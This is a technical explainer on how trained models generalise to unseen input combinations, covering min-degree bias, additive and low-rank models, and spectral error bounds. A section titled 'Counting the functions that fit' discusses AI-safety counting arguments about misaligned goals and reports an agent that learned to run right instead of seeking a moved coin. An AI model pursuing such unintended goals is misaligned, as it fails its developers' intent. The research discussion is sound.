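When the inputs are bits, each 1 or −1, Abbe and colleagues can often identify the exact function that training finds, called the min-degree interpolator. Every function of such bits is a weighted sum of monomials, which are products of distinct bits, and a monomial's degree is the number of bits in it. Of two functions that fit the data, the one with the smaller sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree ranks lower. If the sums are equal, the comparison moves to the next degree down. The min-degree interpolator is the one fit that ranks below all others.

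In the voter example from the previous section, the target is the majority, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. Every fit that depends only on the three votes has the form

majority + (p + q·x₃)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

for some numbers p and q. If we multiply this out, x₁x₂x₃ has the coefficient q − 1/2, so the lowest rank requires q = 1/2. At degree two, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ then have coefficients of −1/2 whatever we do, and x₁x₂ has the coefficient p, so p = 0. The min-degree interpolator is therefore the alternative fit from the previous section,

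(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

It is right on every vote in training but gives 1 at (−1, −1, 1), where the majority is −1.

Abbe and colleagues put the three votes among 37 irrelevant bits and trained four kinds of model on 32,768 examples. None of the four learned the majority function. A random features model, a wide two-layer network with only its output layer trained, learned the min-degree interpolator. A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, came close to it. A fully connected network with four hidden layers and a very wide two-layer network both learned a mixture that retained more of the x₁x₂x₃ term.

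For the random features model there is also a proof, for a large number of input bits d and suitable activation functions. In a typical random feature, a monomial of degree k has a squared coefficient of only about 1/dᵏ, so the output layer needs squared weights of about dᵏ to produce it at full strength. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest total of squared weights. Leaving out constant factors, the totals for d = 40 are roughly

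- majority: (1/4)·40³ + (3/4)·40 = 16,030
- min-degree interpolator: (1/2)·40² + (3/2)·40 = 860.

Without the irrelevant bits, d would be 3 and both totals would be 9. This rough calculation agrees with Abbe and colleagues' finding that the preference for low degree can weaken or disappear when there are few irrelevant bits.

Other details of the set-up also matter. Larger learning rates left more of the high-degree terms in the fully connected network. Abbe and colleagues also tried a Transformer without position information in which each position receives input only from earlier ones. They trained it on the product of two bits, one of which was always 1 in training, so the min-degree fit should have no product term. In two of eight arrangements, the product term kept about half its strength.

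Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied the logical AND of all the inputs, a function with no irrelevant bits. Abbe and colleagues report that Transformers did not learn the min-degree interpolator in this case. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the Transformers learned the function with the shortest program in RASP-L, a small programming language for the kinds of computation that Transformers tend to perform. Abbe and colleagues regard the AND function as a boundary case.

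The rule is less reliable when the inputs are not bits. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a Transformer on inputs with values −1, 0 and 1. The target was x₁x₂, and at least one of these two variables was always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1, but the Transformer came very close to a polynomial of degree 4,

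(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2.

For these inputs, this simplifies to the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The table compares the three functions on the combinations missing from training.

| x₁ and x₂ | Target | Lowest-degree fit | Polynomial close to the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| one 0, the other −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| both −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Most people would call a minimum a simple function, but it is not simple when measured by degree. The result also depends on the learning rate. At a tenth of the original rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps.

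Random features models can also fail to find a lowest-degree fit. Pushkin and colleagues prove that when the target is the constant 1 and x₁ is always 1 in training, a model with the activation function (1 + z)² tends to 0.4·x₁ + 0.6 as the model and the number of inputs grow. They also prove that random features models do find a lowest-degree fit in some settings where the inputs aren't limited to bits, for example with polynomial activations when the random weights are very small.

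### Counting the functions that fit

Almost every function that fits the training data is wrong somewhere else, but this does not by itself mean that training will almost certainly produce a wrong one. In AI safety, inferring that it will is called a counting argument. People usually apply it to goals, arguing that many different goals would lead an AI system to behave well in training and that few of them are what its developers intended.

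In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object that such reasoning would also imply that neural networks cannot generalise at all, which is false. Of the functions that fit any given training set, far more fail on new inputs from the same distribution than succeed. Counting these functions would be informative if training were about equally likely to produce any of them, but training strongly favours simple ones.

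The voter example supports the view that training does not choose at random among functions that fit equally well. With 40 bits, voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 in about 275 billion inputs, none of which are in the training data. If training filled in these outputs at random, it would almost certainly not produce a function that ignores the 37 irrelevant bits. The min-degree interpolator does ignore them, and two of the four models learned it or came close.

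Defenders of counting arguments reply that each function can be weighted by how likely training is to find it. The intended function may still get little weight, because the simplest function that fits the data need not be the intended one. The voter example also supports them. Once the irrelevant bits are gone, only p and q are left to choose, and the preference for low degree leads to the wrong choice. To a person, "whatever most voters chose" is probably the simpler rule, but it has the higher degree.

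The simplest fit can be much further off than this. Suppose the target is the product of 15 bits, each 1 or −1, and the training data contain every input with at most six −1s (9,949 of the 32,768 possible inputs). Abbe and colleagues prove that exactly one polynomial of degree 6 or less fits all of these inputs. By their bound, its mean squared error over all inputs is more than nine million, even though the target is always 1 or −1. In fully connected networks they trained on this task, the full product had less weight in the learned function when the training inputs were limited to fewer −1s.

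Counting the functions that fit the data shows that the data don't determine which one training will choose. Predicting that requires knowing what training favours and how the intended function ranks by that standard. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right. This was not the intended behaviour, but it was simple and fairly predictable. Placing the coin elsewhere in a few per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem, even though an enormous number of odd rules would also have fit the new levels.

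Researchers can sometimes change what training favours without adding such examples. In one of Abbe and colleagues' tasks, the bits form a ring, and the target is the sum of the products of every three neighbouring bits. The first three bits were never all −1 in training. A Transformer replaced the product of these three bits with terms of lower degree, and its generalisation error was 8.14. Abbe and colleagues then added a penalty for outputs that change when the bits are reordered. The Transformer recovered most of the missing product, and the error fell to 0.95. They could choose this penalty because they already knew that the target was symmetric.

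## Why a sum of smaller functions is fixed on unseen combinations

An additive model of the weather table gives temperature and rainfall separate contributions to the chance of lightning:

f(temperature, rainfall) = f₁(temperature) + f₂(rainfall).

Going from a cold day to a warm one then changes the prediction by f₁(warm) − f₁(cold), whatever the rainfall. On dry days this change is 5 − 1 = 4 percentage points. It must also be 4 points on wet days, and cold, wet days have a 3% chance of lightning, so

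f(warm, wet) = f(warm, dry) + f(cold, wet) − f(cold, dry) = 5 + 3 − 1 = 7%.

In the previous section, a model that could represent every table predicted 7% or 0% for this cell, depending on how the analyst coded "cold" and "dry". An additive model that fits the western cells predicts 7% whatever the coding, starting weights or optimiser. It cannot include the interaction term w·r, which changes the prediction only on warm, wet days, so its prediction is wrong if the true chances of lightning contain such an interaction.

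Fitted models usually have small errors in the known cells, so we also need to know how these carry over. Suppose that two additive models differ by a on cold, dry days, by b on cold, wet days and by c on warm, dry days. On warm, wet days they then differ by b + c − a, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(b + c − a)² ≤ 3(a² + b² + c²).

If P gives each of the three seen cells a probability of 1/3, the mean squared difference on P is (a² + b² + c²)/3, and the right-hand side is nine times as large. The two sides are equal when b = c = −a. For a test distribution with only warm, wet days, the restricted error ratio τ is therefore 9, compared with infinity for an unstructured model. If the truth is additive, the error in the empty cell is at most three times the root-mean-square error in the other cells. For example, errors of −1, 1 and 1 points in the seen cells produce an error of 3 points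 in the empty cell.

For additive models, τ is about 2.9 when P is the western shares from the first table and Q is the eastern shares. It is lower than 9 mainly because only a fifth of eastern days are warm and wet.

### Changing one variable at a time

Scientists often have data with this kind of gap. Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, give three examples: two chemical elements that researchers have measured in separate materials but never in the same one, double mutants when only the single mutants are known, and combinations of drugs tested one by one. For two elements A and B, an unstructured model can add any multiple of the product of their amounts without changing its fit to the data, as it could with w·r in the weather table. Checking whether several trained models agree does not reliably detect the problem, because they may all make the same errors outside the data.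 In Sevi and Laulainen's tests on materials, disagreement among models was a poor guide to which pairs of elements they would get wrong.

Additive models make these predictions easy, as Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) note in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, but they allow no interactions. For two drugs with doses x₁ and x₂,

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, 0) + f(0, x₂) − f(0, 0).

The last term is the response of untreated patients. An experiment with one group on each drug and no untreated group would not measure it, so the data would not determine the effect of the combination, even in an additive model. If the experiment includes very small doses and the response is continuous, the analyst can estimate the missing term from the responses to those doses.

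An analyst who doubts that the effects are additive can allow some interactions and make a few joint measurements. Sevi and Laulainen consider polynomials of degree 3 or less in the proportions of six components. For these polynomials, complete data on materials that lack A or B leave exactly six numbers undetermined. Determining them requires at least six measurements of materials that contain both. If the rest of the response is known, m well-chosen measurements with noise variance σ² can reduce the average squared error to the order of 6σ²/m. This is far less work than measuring every combination, but it relies on the true interaction being in the chosen class.

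### When every value appears but the data do not connect

Suppose that the west coast had only cold, wet days and warm, dry days. Every temperature and every rainfall value would still appear in the data. But we could add c to f₁(warm) and subtract c from f₂(dry), with these effects on the predictions:

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | unseen, changes by −c | seen, no change |
| Warm | seen, no change | unseen, changes by +c |

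The western data don't show whether warmth or dryness accounts for the different rate of lightning on warm, dry days. They determine the sum of the two unseen cells, but not the value of either one. The trial without an untreated group has the same layout, with "neither drug" and "both drugs" as its unseen cells.

Matching each variable's distribution between training and testing is not enough, even for an additive model. Suppose half the training days are cold and wet and half are warm and dry, while half the test days are cold and dry and half are warm and wet. Each variable's distribution matches, but τ is infinite. Dong and Ma stress this point because readers might assume that a model made of one-variable functions only needs training data that cover each variable separately.

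A graph can show whether the data determine the unseen cells. It has a node for every value of each variable and a link between any two values that occur together in the training data. The original western data give the links warm–dry, dry–cold and cold–wet, which connect all four nodes, so the data determine the unseen warm, wet cell. With only cold, wet days and warm, dry days, the graph has two separate pieces, and the data don't determine the two unseen cells.

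If a path joins two values, we can find the prediction for their combination by alternately adding and subtracting the predictions along the path. Suppose there are also mild days and damp days, and the data contain the path warm–dry–cold–damp–mild–wet. Then

f(warm, wet) = f(warm, dry) − f(cold, dry) + f(cold, damp) − f(mild, damp) + f(mild, wet).

The contributions of dry, cold, damp and mild each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave f₁(warm) + f₂(wet). If the graph is connected, every combination has such a path, so the training data determine the additive model's value in every cell of the table.

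If the graph has several pieces, we can choose a separate constant for each piece, add it to all the piece's values of f₁ and subtract it from all its values of f₂, without changing the prediction for any combination within the piece. Using the same constant for every piece changes no predictions, but using different constants for two pieces changes the predictions for combinations that take one value from each. A value that never appears in training is a node without links, so the training data do not constrain its contribution.

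A connected graph can be sparse. Combining 20 temperature levels with 30 rainfall levels gives 600 combinations, but 49 links are enough to connect the 50 nodes. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* applies a similar count to image classifiers.

This 2025 paper assumes that a network represents each image as a sum of vectors, one for each of two concepts, such as shape and colour. Under this assumption, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that is right on all the others. With 100 values per concept, that is 200 combinations out of 10,000. The arrangement also matters. With four shapes and four colours, we could pair each of the first two shapes with both of the first two colours, and each of the last two shapes with both of the last two colours. Every value would appear in two combinations, but the graph would have two separate pieces.

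### The same condition in wages and in facts

Economists encountered this condition when they began to model a worker's wage as the sum of a worker effect and a firm effect. Workers who change jobs link firms into a network. If nobody moves between two groups of firms, we cannot tell from wage data whether one group pays more or merely employs workers who would earn more anywhere. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, note that analysts usually keep only the largest connected piece of the network. Test scores can be modeled the same way, as the sum of a student effect and a teacher effect.

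A single new fact linking two groups of entities can determine many predictions at once. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) trained small linear networks on invented facts of the form "a stands in relation r to b". The network gives each entity a position and each relation a displacement, and learns a fact by making the position of a plus the displacement of r equal the position of b. In one experiment, the entities formed two separate grids that used the same relations. The training facts determined the shape of each grid, but the whole second grid could shift without changing the fit.

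Rydel then asked 80 questions about pairs with one entity in each grid. The networks got at most one right on average. After Rydel added one fact joining the grids and continued training, networks with one, two and three layers got an average of 77.8, 79.9 and 80.0 right. Copies trained further on only the old facts still averaged below one. One-layer networks took a median of about 24,000 passes through the data to reach 72 correct answers. Moving the second grid into place also made the networks get at least one of the original facts wrong in 468 of 600 runs, and all but one of these runs recovered.

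Rydel credits the criterion behind this experiment to Searle's 1971 textbook *Linear Models*. In a linear model, exact data determine a quantity if and only if it is a weighted sum of the quantities in the data. The criterion also applies to the weather table, where the weights for the warm, wet cell are 1, 1 and −1.

### A bound for any two discrete variables

A connected graph makes the unseen predictions unique, but they may still be very sensitive to small errors. Dong and Ma's first theorem bounds this sensitivity. Let x₁ and x₂ be discrete variables, let F be the class of all additive functions f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), and let M be the largest ratio of test to training probability for any single value of either variable. Then

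τ(P, Q, F) ≤ (2/λ₂) · M.

The number λ₂ measures how well the training data connect the graph. To define it, take any two functions g₁(x₁) and g₂(x₂) that have the same mean under P and are not both zero. λ₂ is the smallest possible value of

E_P[(g₁ + g₂)²] / (E_P[g₁²] + E_P[g₂²]).

It is low if two sizeable functions can nearly cancel each other on the training data. Dong and Ma define it equivalently as the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with a row and a column for every node. The diagonal entries are 1, the entries for values i and j of different variables are P(i, j)/√(P(i)·P(j)), and all other entries are 0.

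For the proof, let g = g₁ + g₂ be the difference between two additive models. Moving a constant from g₁ to g₂ does not change g, so we can assume both parts have the same mean under P.

1. Since (g₁ + g₂)² ≤ 2g₁² + 2g₂², the disagreement on the test distribution, E_Q[g²], is at most 2(E_Q[g₁²] + E_Q[g₂²]).
2. Each of these two averages involves a single variable. The folklore guarantee, applied to that variable alone, gives E_Q[g₁²] ≤ M · E_P[g₁²], and likewise for g₂.
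3. By the definition of λ₂, E_P[g₁²] + E_P[g₂²] is at most E_P[g²]/λ₂.

Together, these give E_Q[g²] ≤ (2M/λ₂) · E_P[g²]. ∎

The bound is finite if training covers every value that Q can produce and λ₂ is positive. λ₂ is zero only if g₁ and g₂ can cancel on every seen combination without both being zero. If they cancel, g₁ equals some constant on each connected piece of the graph, and g₂ equals minus that constant. With one piece, the constant must be zero because g₁ and g₂ have equal means. With two or more pieces, the constants can differ and have a weighted average of zero, so λ₂ is zero. Hence λ₂ is positive exactly when the graph is connected.

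For the table with equal weight on three cells, the matrix has eigenvalues 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, so λ₂ = 0.5. If all test days are warm and wet, warm days and wet days are each three times as common as in training, so M = 3. The bound is 2/0.5 · 3 = 12, while the exact value is 9. For the west and east coasts, the marginals match, so M = 1. Since λ₂ is about 0.47, the bound is about 4.3, while the exact value is about 2.9.

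### Weak links

Suppose that 49.5% of training days are cold and wet, 49.5% are warm and dry, and the remaining 1% are cold and dry. The graph is connected, but only through the cold, dry days. λ₂ falls to about 0.02, and for a test distribution with only warm, wet days the bound rises to about 204. The exact value of τ is

1/0.495 + 1/0.495 + 1/0.01 = 104.

An error of 5 points on the rare cold, dry days adds only 0.25 to the mean squared training error, but it moves the prediction for warm, wet days by the full 5 points.

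This sum follows a formula for electrical circuits in which each link is a wire whose resistance is 1 divided by its probability. For a test distribution with a single combination, τ is the resistance of the whole network between the two values. If we reverse the sign of f₂, the sums become differences, which correspond to voltages, and the squared disagreement on P corresponds to the power lost in the wires. Resistances in series add up, so a long path or a rare link makes τ large, while parallel routes reduce it. For example, suppose that the five cells warm–dry, cold–dry, cold–wet, mild–dry and mild–wet each have a probability of 1/5. The route from warm to wet through cold has a resistance of 15, and the second route, through mild, lowers the total to 10.

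λ₂ also appears in the work on wages and test scores, where it limits how precisely analysts can estimate the separate effects. Jochmans and Weidner relate it to the Cheeger constant C, which measures how easily the graph comes apart. To find C, split the nodes into two groups, divide the weight of the links between the groups by the total weight of the links at each node in the lighter group, and take the split with the smallest result. Then

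2C ≥ λ₂ ≥ C²/2.

In the example with 1% cold, dry days, C is 0.01, and λ₂ is just below its upper limit of 0.02.

Real networks can be this weakly connected, as Jochmans and Weidner found for a network of elementary school teachers in North Carolina. In a simple model with equally noisy outcomes, the usual standard errors for teacher effects were about 40% too small on average, and the estimated effects varied more than the true ones. A network of occupations from a British household survey was much better connected, and the usual standard errors there were quite accurate.

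Regularisation can stabilise the estimates, but it adds another assumption. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (He and Robin, 2026) adds a penalty on large worker and firm effects. On French wage data, ordinary least squares gave a negative covariance between the two kinds of effect, as though better-paid workers tended to work at worse-paying firms. With the penalty, the covariance was positive, which the paper considers more reasonable. But where the links are weak, the estimates depend more on the penalty and less on the wages.

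### More than two variables

For k discrete variables, Dong and Ma prove that

τ(P, Q, F) ≤ (k/λ_k) · M,

where λ_k is the k-th smallest eigenvalue of a similar matrix, built from the joint distributions of all pairs of variables. The first k − 1 eigenvalues are always zero because we can move constants between the k components without changing their sum.

With three or more variables, it is no longer enough to check that the graph for each pair is connected. Suppose that we add wind to the weather data, and that the west coast has only these three kinds of day:

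| Temperature | Rainfall | Wind | Chance of lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Dry | Calm | 1% |
| Cold | Wet | Windy | 3% |
| Warm | Dry | Windy | 5% |

For each pair of variables, three of the four combinations occur, and the graph is connected. But an additive model now has four free numbers (a starting level and one effect for each variable), and the data give only three equations. If wind adds s points, rain must add 2 − s and warmth 4 − s. The prediction for a warm, wet, windy day is then 7 − s, and s can be anything. Here λ₃ = 0, so the theorem gives no finite bound. Leaving wind out would make the prediction unique again, but that assumes wind has no effect.

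### Normally distributed variables

Dong and Ma's second theorem covers d real-valued variables. It assumes that each variable has the same distribution in training and testing, and that every pair of variables has a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve. The component functions can have any shape, as long as their average squares are finite. Then

τ(P, Q, F) ≤ d / λ_min,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the training correlation matrix. This is the smallest variance that a weighted sum of the standardised variables can have when the squared weights add up to 1.

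For two variables with correlation ρ, λ_min is 1 − |ρ|, so the bound is 2/(1 − |ρ|). It is 20 at a correlation of 0.9 and 200 at 0.99. With perfect correlation, λ_min is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

In the two-variable case, the unseen combinations could in principle appear in training, because a joint normal distribution covers the whole plane unless the correlation is perfect. But at a correlation of 0.99, an input with x₁ two standard deviations above its mean and x₂ two below puts x₁ − x₂ about 28 standard deviations from its mean, so no realistic sample would contain it. If the test variables are uncorrelated, the ratio of test to training density has no upper limit, so τ is infinite for unstructured models.

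The proof of this theorem extends the one for discrete variables. It breaks each component function into Hermite polynomials, which start with 1, x and x² − 1. For two standardised normal variables with correlation ρ, the polynomials of degree n in x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρⁿ, and polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. Each degree therefore contributes separately to the disagreement. At degree n, the squared disagreement is at least 1 − |ρ|ⁿ times the sum of the two separate squares, even after cancellation between the two variables. This factor is smallest at n = 1, so λ₂ = 1 − |ρ|.

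Straight lines are the hardest case, so allowing curved components does not make λ₂ any smaller. When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the degree-two polynomials have a correlation of only 0.81. The bound is nearly tight. If two models differ by x₁ − x₂, their mean squared difference is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 in training. If the test correlation is −0.9, this difference rises to 2(1 + 0.9) = 3.8, 19 times as large.

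With three or more variables, the theorem also applies to some distributions with large empty regions, because it requires only each pair of variables to be jointly normal. Suppose we start with three independent standard normal variables and keep only the points where the product x₁x₂x₃ is positive. This removes half of the space, but any two of the variables are still independent and normal. Let this be the training distribution P, and let the test distribution Q be the same construction with a negative product. The training and test inputs never coincide, so a model without additive structure could take any values on the test half. But the difference between two additive models is itself a sum g₁ + g₂ + g₃. When we expand its square, each term involves at most two variables, and every pair has the same distribution under P and Q. The mean squared difference between the models is therefore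 the same under both, and τ is exactly 1.

The third theorem replaces single variables with two groups of variables. The model is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are now vectors, so each component can include any interaction within its own group. All the variables together must have a joint normal distribution with mean zero in both training and testing. Each group must have the same distribution in both, and its variables must be uncorrelated with variance 1. Then

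τ(P, Q, F) ≤ 2 / λ_min,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the training covariance matrix for all the variables. It equals 1 minus the largest correlation between any weighted sum of the first group and any weighted sum of the second. The bound does not grow with the number of variables if this correlation stays the same.

Larger groups of variables allow a richer model, but the joint distribution of each group must then match between the training and test data. The proof for two groups rotates them so that each variable in one is correlated with at most one variable in the other. With three groups, a rotation that works for one pair generally does not work for another, and Dong and Ma leave that case open.

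### A simulation with neural networks

Dong and Ma tested the third theorem with two groups of 256 variables. In training, each variable in one group had a correlation of 0.9 with a weighted sum of the other group's variables. The test distribution used different, randomly chosen weighted sums. The bound on τ was therefore 20. The true function was a sum of two random two-layer networks, one for each group, and its outputs had no noise.

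The training and test inputs hardly overlap in practice. If we subtract from each variable in the first group the weighted sum it is matched with in training, the squared length of the resulting vector is typically about 51 in training, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and about 512 in testing.

The structured model was a sum of two networks with 512 hidden units each, and the unstructured model was a single network with 1,024 hidden units that received all 512 variables. The unstructured model could represent everything the structured one could. Dong and Ma drew fresh examples at every step, about 100 million in total for the structured model. They trained the unstructured model slightly longer so that both reached a similar training loss. They also tried other sizes and two penalties on the weights.

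| Model | ID loss | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.00100 | 0.00118 |
| Unstructured, 1,024 units | 0.00105 | 0.01235 |
| Unstructured, 512 units | 0.01688 | 0.07774 |
| Unstructured, 2,048 units | 0.00129 | 0.01395 |
| Unstructured, L1 penalty | 0.00116 | 0.00899 |
| Unstructured, L2 penalty | 0.00142 | 0.01623 |

The structured model's loss rose by 18%, far less than the twentyfold increase the theorem allows. However, the true function was additive, so the structured model already had the right form. The comparison shows how much the right structure can help, but not how often real problems are additive.

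The main unstructured model had an OOD loss about ten times that of the structured model, far from the unlimited error that the unstructured model's function class permits. Its loss grew by a factor of about 12, which would have satisfied even the bound for additive models.

Neither changing the model's size nor adding a penalty closed the gap. The L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss, seemed a natural choice because it tends to make weights exactly zero. When the structured model is written as a single network, half of its first-layer weights are zero, since each hidden unit receives only one group of inputs. The penalty reduced the OOD loss only to 0.00899, still more than seven times that of the model with the separation built in.

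## Other known ways of combining smaller functions

An additive model leaves out every interaction. Other combining rules allow some interactions, but they need more from the data. In the cases below, the analyst knows the variables and the rule, and training only has to find the components.

### How many numbers the data must determine

With 20 yes-or-no variables, coded 1 and 0, a general function has a separate value for each of 1,048,576 inputs. An additive model has only 21 numbers, a starting level and one effect per variable. Adding an interaction for each of the 190 pairs gives

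f(x) = c + (a₁x₁ + ... + a₂₀x₂₀) + (b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₃x₁x₃ + ...),

which has 211 numbers. Interactions among three variables would bring the total to 1,351.

The pairwise model can be fitted from as few as 211 inputs: the one with no yeses, the 20 with one and the 190 with two. For example, b₁₂ is the output when variables 1 and 2 are both yes, minus the two outputs when only one of them is, plus the output when neither is. The model then predicts the other 1,048,365 outputs. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) reports a similar gain for models that generate data. With d factors, about d training environments that each shift a single factor can be enough to generate roughly 2ᵈ unseen combinations.

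A component can be any function of its own variables, so it has the same freedom as a small unstructured model. If variables 1 and 2 are never both yes in training, the data do not determine b₁₂, just as they do not determine the coefficient of w·r in the weather table. A component of k variables therefore needs training data on the k-variable combinations it will be used on.

Covering these combinations is necessary but not enough. Eight inputs can show all four combinations of every pair of variables, but their eight outputs cannot determine 211 numbers. In one such set of inputs, every variable is no in the first input, and each variable is yes in a different four of the other seven. Any two of these groups of four overlap, and neither contains the other, so every pair of variables also shows yes-yes, yes-no and no-yes.

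Even when the data determine the model, small errors in the training outputs can cause much larger errors in predictions. To predict the output for 20 yeses from the 211 inputs above, the pairwise model adds the 190 outputs for pairs, subtracts 18 times each of the 20 outputs for single variables, and adds 171 times the output for no yeses. If each output is off by 0.01, the prediction can be off by as much as 7.21. For an additive model fitted to its 21 inputs, the maximum is 0.39. Training inputs with many yeses would make the pairwise model less sensitive to these errors.

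### Products

Components can also multiply. Suppose that a table has entries y(i, j) = a_i · b_j. Then

y(2,2) = y(1,2) · y(2,1) / y(1,1),

because a₁ and b₁ cancel. For the weather table, this gives a 3 · 5 / 1 = 15% chance of lightning on warm, wet days, compared with 7% for the additive model. Both models fit the western data exactly, so those data cannot tell us which rule is right.

If all entries are positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the results for additive models apply to the logarithms. But an error in a logarithm corresponds to a relative error in the original number, so when y(1,1) is small, even a small absolute error in it can change the prediction for y(2,2) a lot. If the true value of y(1,1) is 0.1 and the analyst measures 0.05, the prediction doubles. If y(1,1) is zero, then a₁ or b₁ is zero. If a₁ is zero, y(1,2) is also zero, and the data don't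 determine b₂.

For this reason, the restricted error ratio τ is infinite for the class of all product tables. The table of zeros and the table given by a = b = (0.01, 1) differ by at most 0.01 in the three seen cells and by 1 in the unseen cell. If the seen cells are equally common, the squared disagreement in the unseen cell is about 15,000 times the average over the seen cells, and replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number makes this ratio arbitrarily large. A guarantee for products must therefore assume that the factors are not too close to zero.

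### Tables that are sums of products

A table that is a sum of r products, but not of fewer, has rank r. Additive tables have rank 2 at most, since f₁(i) + f₂(j) equals f₁(i) · 1 + 1 · f₂(j). A 100-by-100 table of rank 2 has 10,000 entries but only 396 free numbers. Filling in the missing entries of such a table is called low-rank matrix completion. Here is an example of rank 2:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
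|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 4 | 3 | unseen |

In the first two rows, the third column is the sum of the other two. At rank 2 the same must hold in the third row, so the missing entry is 7. In general, if M₁₁ is the block of rows and columns that the data cover fully, M₁₂ and M₂₁ are the blocks beside and below it, and M₁₁ is invertible with the same rank as the whole table, the missing block is

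M₂₂ = M₂₁ · M₁₁⁻¹ · M₁₂.

This is the single-product formula with matrices in place of numbers, and it fails in the same way when M₁₁ is close to having a lower rank.

Simchowitz and colleagues extend this to functions of any two variables or groups of variables, where the output is the dot product of two learned vectors, f(x) · g(y). In the notation of the weather table, w·r is 1 in the unseen block and 0 in the others. If the true function is 1 + w·r, a sum of two products, the constant 1 fits the three seen blocks perfectly but is wrong by 1 throughout the unseen one. To exclude this case, they assume that every feature that matters in the unseen block also varies in the fully covered block. Allowing more products than necessary can also cause errors. If the true function is the constant 1 but the analyst allows two products, 1 + w·r fits the seen blocks perfectly and is wrong by 1 throughout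 the unseen one, even though the true function meets all the assumptions.

Real tables rarely have an exact rank. Usually each further product matters a little less than the one before, with no sharp cutoff. Earlier theory for tables with a systematically missing block required an exact rank or a sharp drop. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary training can still work if the strength of the i-th product falls like 1/i^(1+γ) with γ above 3 and none of the learned products is too weak. They also give a two-stage method that works for any γ above 0. The first stage trains a model with too many products and keeps those that are strong enough in the fully covered block. The second stage trains a smaller model on both the data and the first model's predictions. The method also needs extra inputs from the covered block, but not their outputs.

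### Turning out-of-range values into unseen combinations

Netanyahu and colleagues use products to extrapolate in a single variable. Their method, bilinear transduction, predicts the output at x by comparing x with a training input x′, called the anchor:

h(x) = f(x − x′) · g(x′),

where f and g are neural networks that return vectors. Suppose that the training inputs run from 20 to 40 and the new input is 45. With the anchor 30, the difference is 15. Both numbers are familiar, since 30 is a training input and many pairs of training inputs lie 15 apart. Only the combination is new, because two numbers that add up to 45 never occurred together in training.

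This works if the true function is a sum of a few products of the anchor and the difference. The sine function needs only two:

sin(x′ + Δ) = sin Δ · cos x′ + cos Δ · sin x′.

In experiments, the method extrapolated periodic functions well and polynomials badly. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the success on periodic functions to the low rank that periodicity produces. Low rank cannot be the whole explanation, because a polynomial of degree n also needs only n + 1 products.

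The method can extrapolate only a limited distance. Training inputs between 20 and 40 differ by at most 20, so the largest input it can build from a familiar input and a familiar difference is 40 + 20 = 60. In a test on increasingly distant inputs, its predictions were accurate up to about one training-range width beyond the edge of the range.

Netanyahu and colleagues also prove a bound on the test error:

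test error ≤ κ²(1 + 64·M⁴/σ⁴) · training error,

provided that the training error is at most σ²/(4κ). Here κ measures how well training covers the three known blocks, M is a limit on the size of the outputs, and σ² measures how strongly the weakest product shows up in the first block. With M = 1, σ² = 0.5 and κ = 3, the lowest value κ can take, the factor is 2,313. The bound is finite, but it would rarely reassure anyone in practice.

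The results in simulation were much better. In one task, a robot arm learned to push an object to goals on one side of a table and was then tested with goals on the other side. The table below gives the average final error for this task and two others. The plain comparison network also receives the anchor and the difference, but is not required to multiply separate components.

| Task outside the training range | Ordinary network | Plain comparison network | Bilinear transduction |
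|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing to goals on the other side | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Striking much lighter balls | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Finding where to grasp larger, turned objects | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the product form. A linear model did as well as bilinear transduction on an easier task, reaching for a goal without pushing anything.

The method needs a representation in which the difference between two inputs is meaningful, which is harder to find for photographs than for positions. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applies the method to agents that learn only from recorded experience, and *Known Unknowns* (2025) to the properties of materials and molecules.

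### Any known rule

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a theorem for a broad class of combining rules. The true function has the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), ..., φ_K(z_K)),

where each z_k is a group of variables, the φ's are unknown components and C is a known, differentiable rule. Their running example is an image of two small shapes, called sprites. Five numbers describe each sprite: its horizontal and vertical position, shape, size and colour. Each component draws one sprite on its own canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other.

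The theorem has two main conditions on the training distribution.

- **Compositional support.** Each group z_k has the same support in training as in testing. Every sprite that appears in a test image must have appeared in training, though not necessarily beside the same partner.
- **Sufficient support.** For every value of z_k, the training examples with that value must together reveal the component's whole output. Formally, the derivatives of C with respect to φ_k, added up over a finite set of these examples, must form a matrix of full rank.

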